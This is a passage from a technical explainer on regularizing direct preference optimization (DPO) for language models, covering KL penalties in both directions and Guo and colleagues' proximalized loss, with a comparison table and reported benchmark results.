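KL(π₀ ‖ π) averages log(π₀(y)/π(y)) over the reference policy's responses, so it becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability. Fisch and colleagues add γ times this divergence to DPO. With a separate parameter for each response, both terms are convex, and setting the derivatives to zero gives

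π(y⁺) = π₀(y⁺) + s/γ and π(y⁻) = π₀(y⁻) − s/γ,

where s = βσ(−βh) is the size of the slope of the DPO loss. Every other response keeps exactly its reference probability. This is the first method here that gives a good answer to both questions. The minimizer is finite and unique, up to a shift of all the parameters, and the preferred response gains precisely what the rejected one loses.

A computer can't sum over all possible responses, so the developer has to estimate the divergence. Apart from a constant, it is the average of −log π(y) over responses sampled from the reference, which makes it a supervised term on the reference policy's own output. In their analysis Fisch and colleagues use only the responses in the dataset. For a fixed π(y⁺), and as long as γ is less than β, the best gap is then

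h = (1/β) log(β/γ − 1),

unless the probabilities run out first. This is Kruzhilov's formula for a run that ends when the slope falls to γ. Over the course of their training runs, Fisch and colleagues raised γ from 0.0001 to 0.01. At β = 0.1 these values put h at 69 and 22, so a finite optimum can still be extreme. The shortcut also gives up the control over unseen responses, because nothing in the loss now stops their probability from falling to zero.

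Using the full penalty means assuming that every response the reference policy produces should keep some probability, and that the reference policy's probabilities are right wherever there are no labels. The penalty also does not make an unreliable reward safe. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some restricted policy classes, DPO with this penalty can still put too much probability on a response that the data barely cover.

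The original RLHF objective uses the opposite direction of KL divergence as its penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀) averages over the policy's own responses and stays finite when the probability of one of them falls to zero. Suppose there are two responses, equally likely under the reference, and let q be the policy's probability of the rejected one. Near q = 0, the DPO loss is about q^β, and a penalty with weight λ changes by about λq log q. For β below 1, q^β is much larger in magnitude, so the total loss rises as q moves away from 0. Zero is then a local minimum, which the policy can reach only with infinite parameters. For β of 1 or more, the penalty dominates near zero, and the minimizer is finite.

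At β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the total loss has a minimum of 0.688 at h = 0.2. It then rises until the rejected response's probability has fallen to 0.8 percent, and declines towards 0.693 as that probability goes to zero. A training run that starts at the reference would settle at h = 0.2. With λ = 0.5, it would settle at about h = 0.4, but no finite minimizer exists because the loss falls below its value there as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. With λ below about 0.21, the local minimum disappears and h grows without limit.

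In RLHF with a finite reward, the KL penalty keeps every response's probability above zero because the penalty's slope becomes infinite as that probability approaches zero. When β is below 1, the slope of the DPO loss also becomes infinite there, and it grows faster than the penalty's.

### Proximalized preference optimization

Guo and colleagues look for the missing penalty inside the DPO loss itself. For one unanimous pair with implicit reward gap u = βh,

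−log σ(u) = −u/2 + K(u) + log 2,

where K(u) is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(u). The first term depends on the label and favours a larger gap. The second ignores the label and pulls the gap towards 0. For large u, K(u) is close to u/2 − log 2, so the two terms cancel and the loss flattens out at 0 instead of turning up. Multiplying K by any α above 1 breaks the tie. The best gap is then log((α + 1)/(α − 1)), which is log 3 for α = 2.

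A larger α bounds the gap but does not determine the absolute probabilities. To anchor these, Guo and colleagues also apply K to pairs that annotators never compared. They group all responses outside the dataset into a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones, so including it takes almost no extra computation. They prove that a finite optimum exists whenever α is large enough.

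At one value of α, the method is equivalent to ordinary DPO with extra data in which each labelled response has tied with the hyper response. The ties prevent divergence because they satisfy Ford's condition. A tie counts as half a win in each direction, so a path of wins leads from the rejected response through the hyper response back to the preferred one, making the graph strongly connected. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets the share of comparisons that are between labelled responses. As η approaches 1, the ties disappear and the divergence returns.

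The table shows the policy that minimizes each loss in the three-response example at β = 1. Both KL penalties have weight 1, and η is ½.

| Loss | Gap h | Preferred | Rejected | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.50 | anything up to 62.2% | 61% of the preferred response's share | the remainder |
| DPO plus KL(π ‖ π₀) | 1.59 | 63.0% | 12.9% | 24.1% |
| DPO plus KL(π₀ ‖ π) | 1.25 | 62.2% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
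| Proximalized | 1.06 | 60.9% | 21.2% | 18.0% |

Real responses are long, and each has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 before and after training. The ties then pull each labelled response's log-ratio towards 0. With one pair per prompt, η = ½ and β = 0.1, the optimum raises the preferred response's log-probability by 5.3 and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. These results assume that the policy can set each probability freely. A network with shared parameters might not reach the optimum, but its loss would still rise if both responses became much less likely together.

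Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data. At β = 0.1, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate fell sharply, while length and win rate both stayed steady under the proximalized loss. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over a range of β. The proximalized loss scored 20.2 on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4 for DPO, and 29.0 on IFEval, compared with 19.2. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC and on the raw AlpacaEval win rate.

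A harder test distinguishes the effect of α from that of β. The method also accepts single responses marked as good or bad, and the researchers discarded 99 percent of the good responses from the dialogue data. With α at 2.5, the model produced repetitive nonsense and won only 5.6 percent of comparisons. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold did not fix this. Raising α did: the win rate rose to 35.2 percent with α at 10 and to 57.2 percent with α at 17.5, slightly above the 53.4 percent that the model reached with all the data. With α at 25, it fell to 52.0 percent.

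The ties are invented data that encode an assumption about the reference policy. They treat each labelled response as, on average, no better or worse than the responses annotators did not see. The reference policy's odds between that response and the unseen ones are therefore taken as correct until a label contradicts them. If both responses to a prompt are bad, the proximalized loss still raises the probability of the less bad one.
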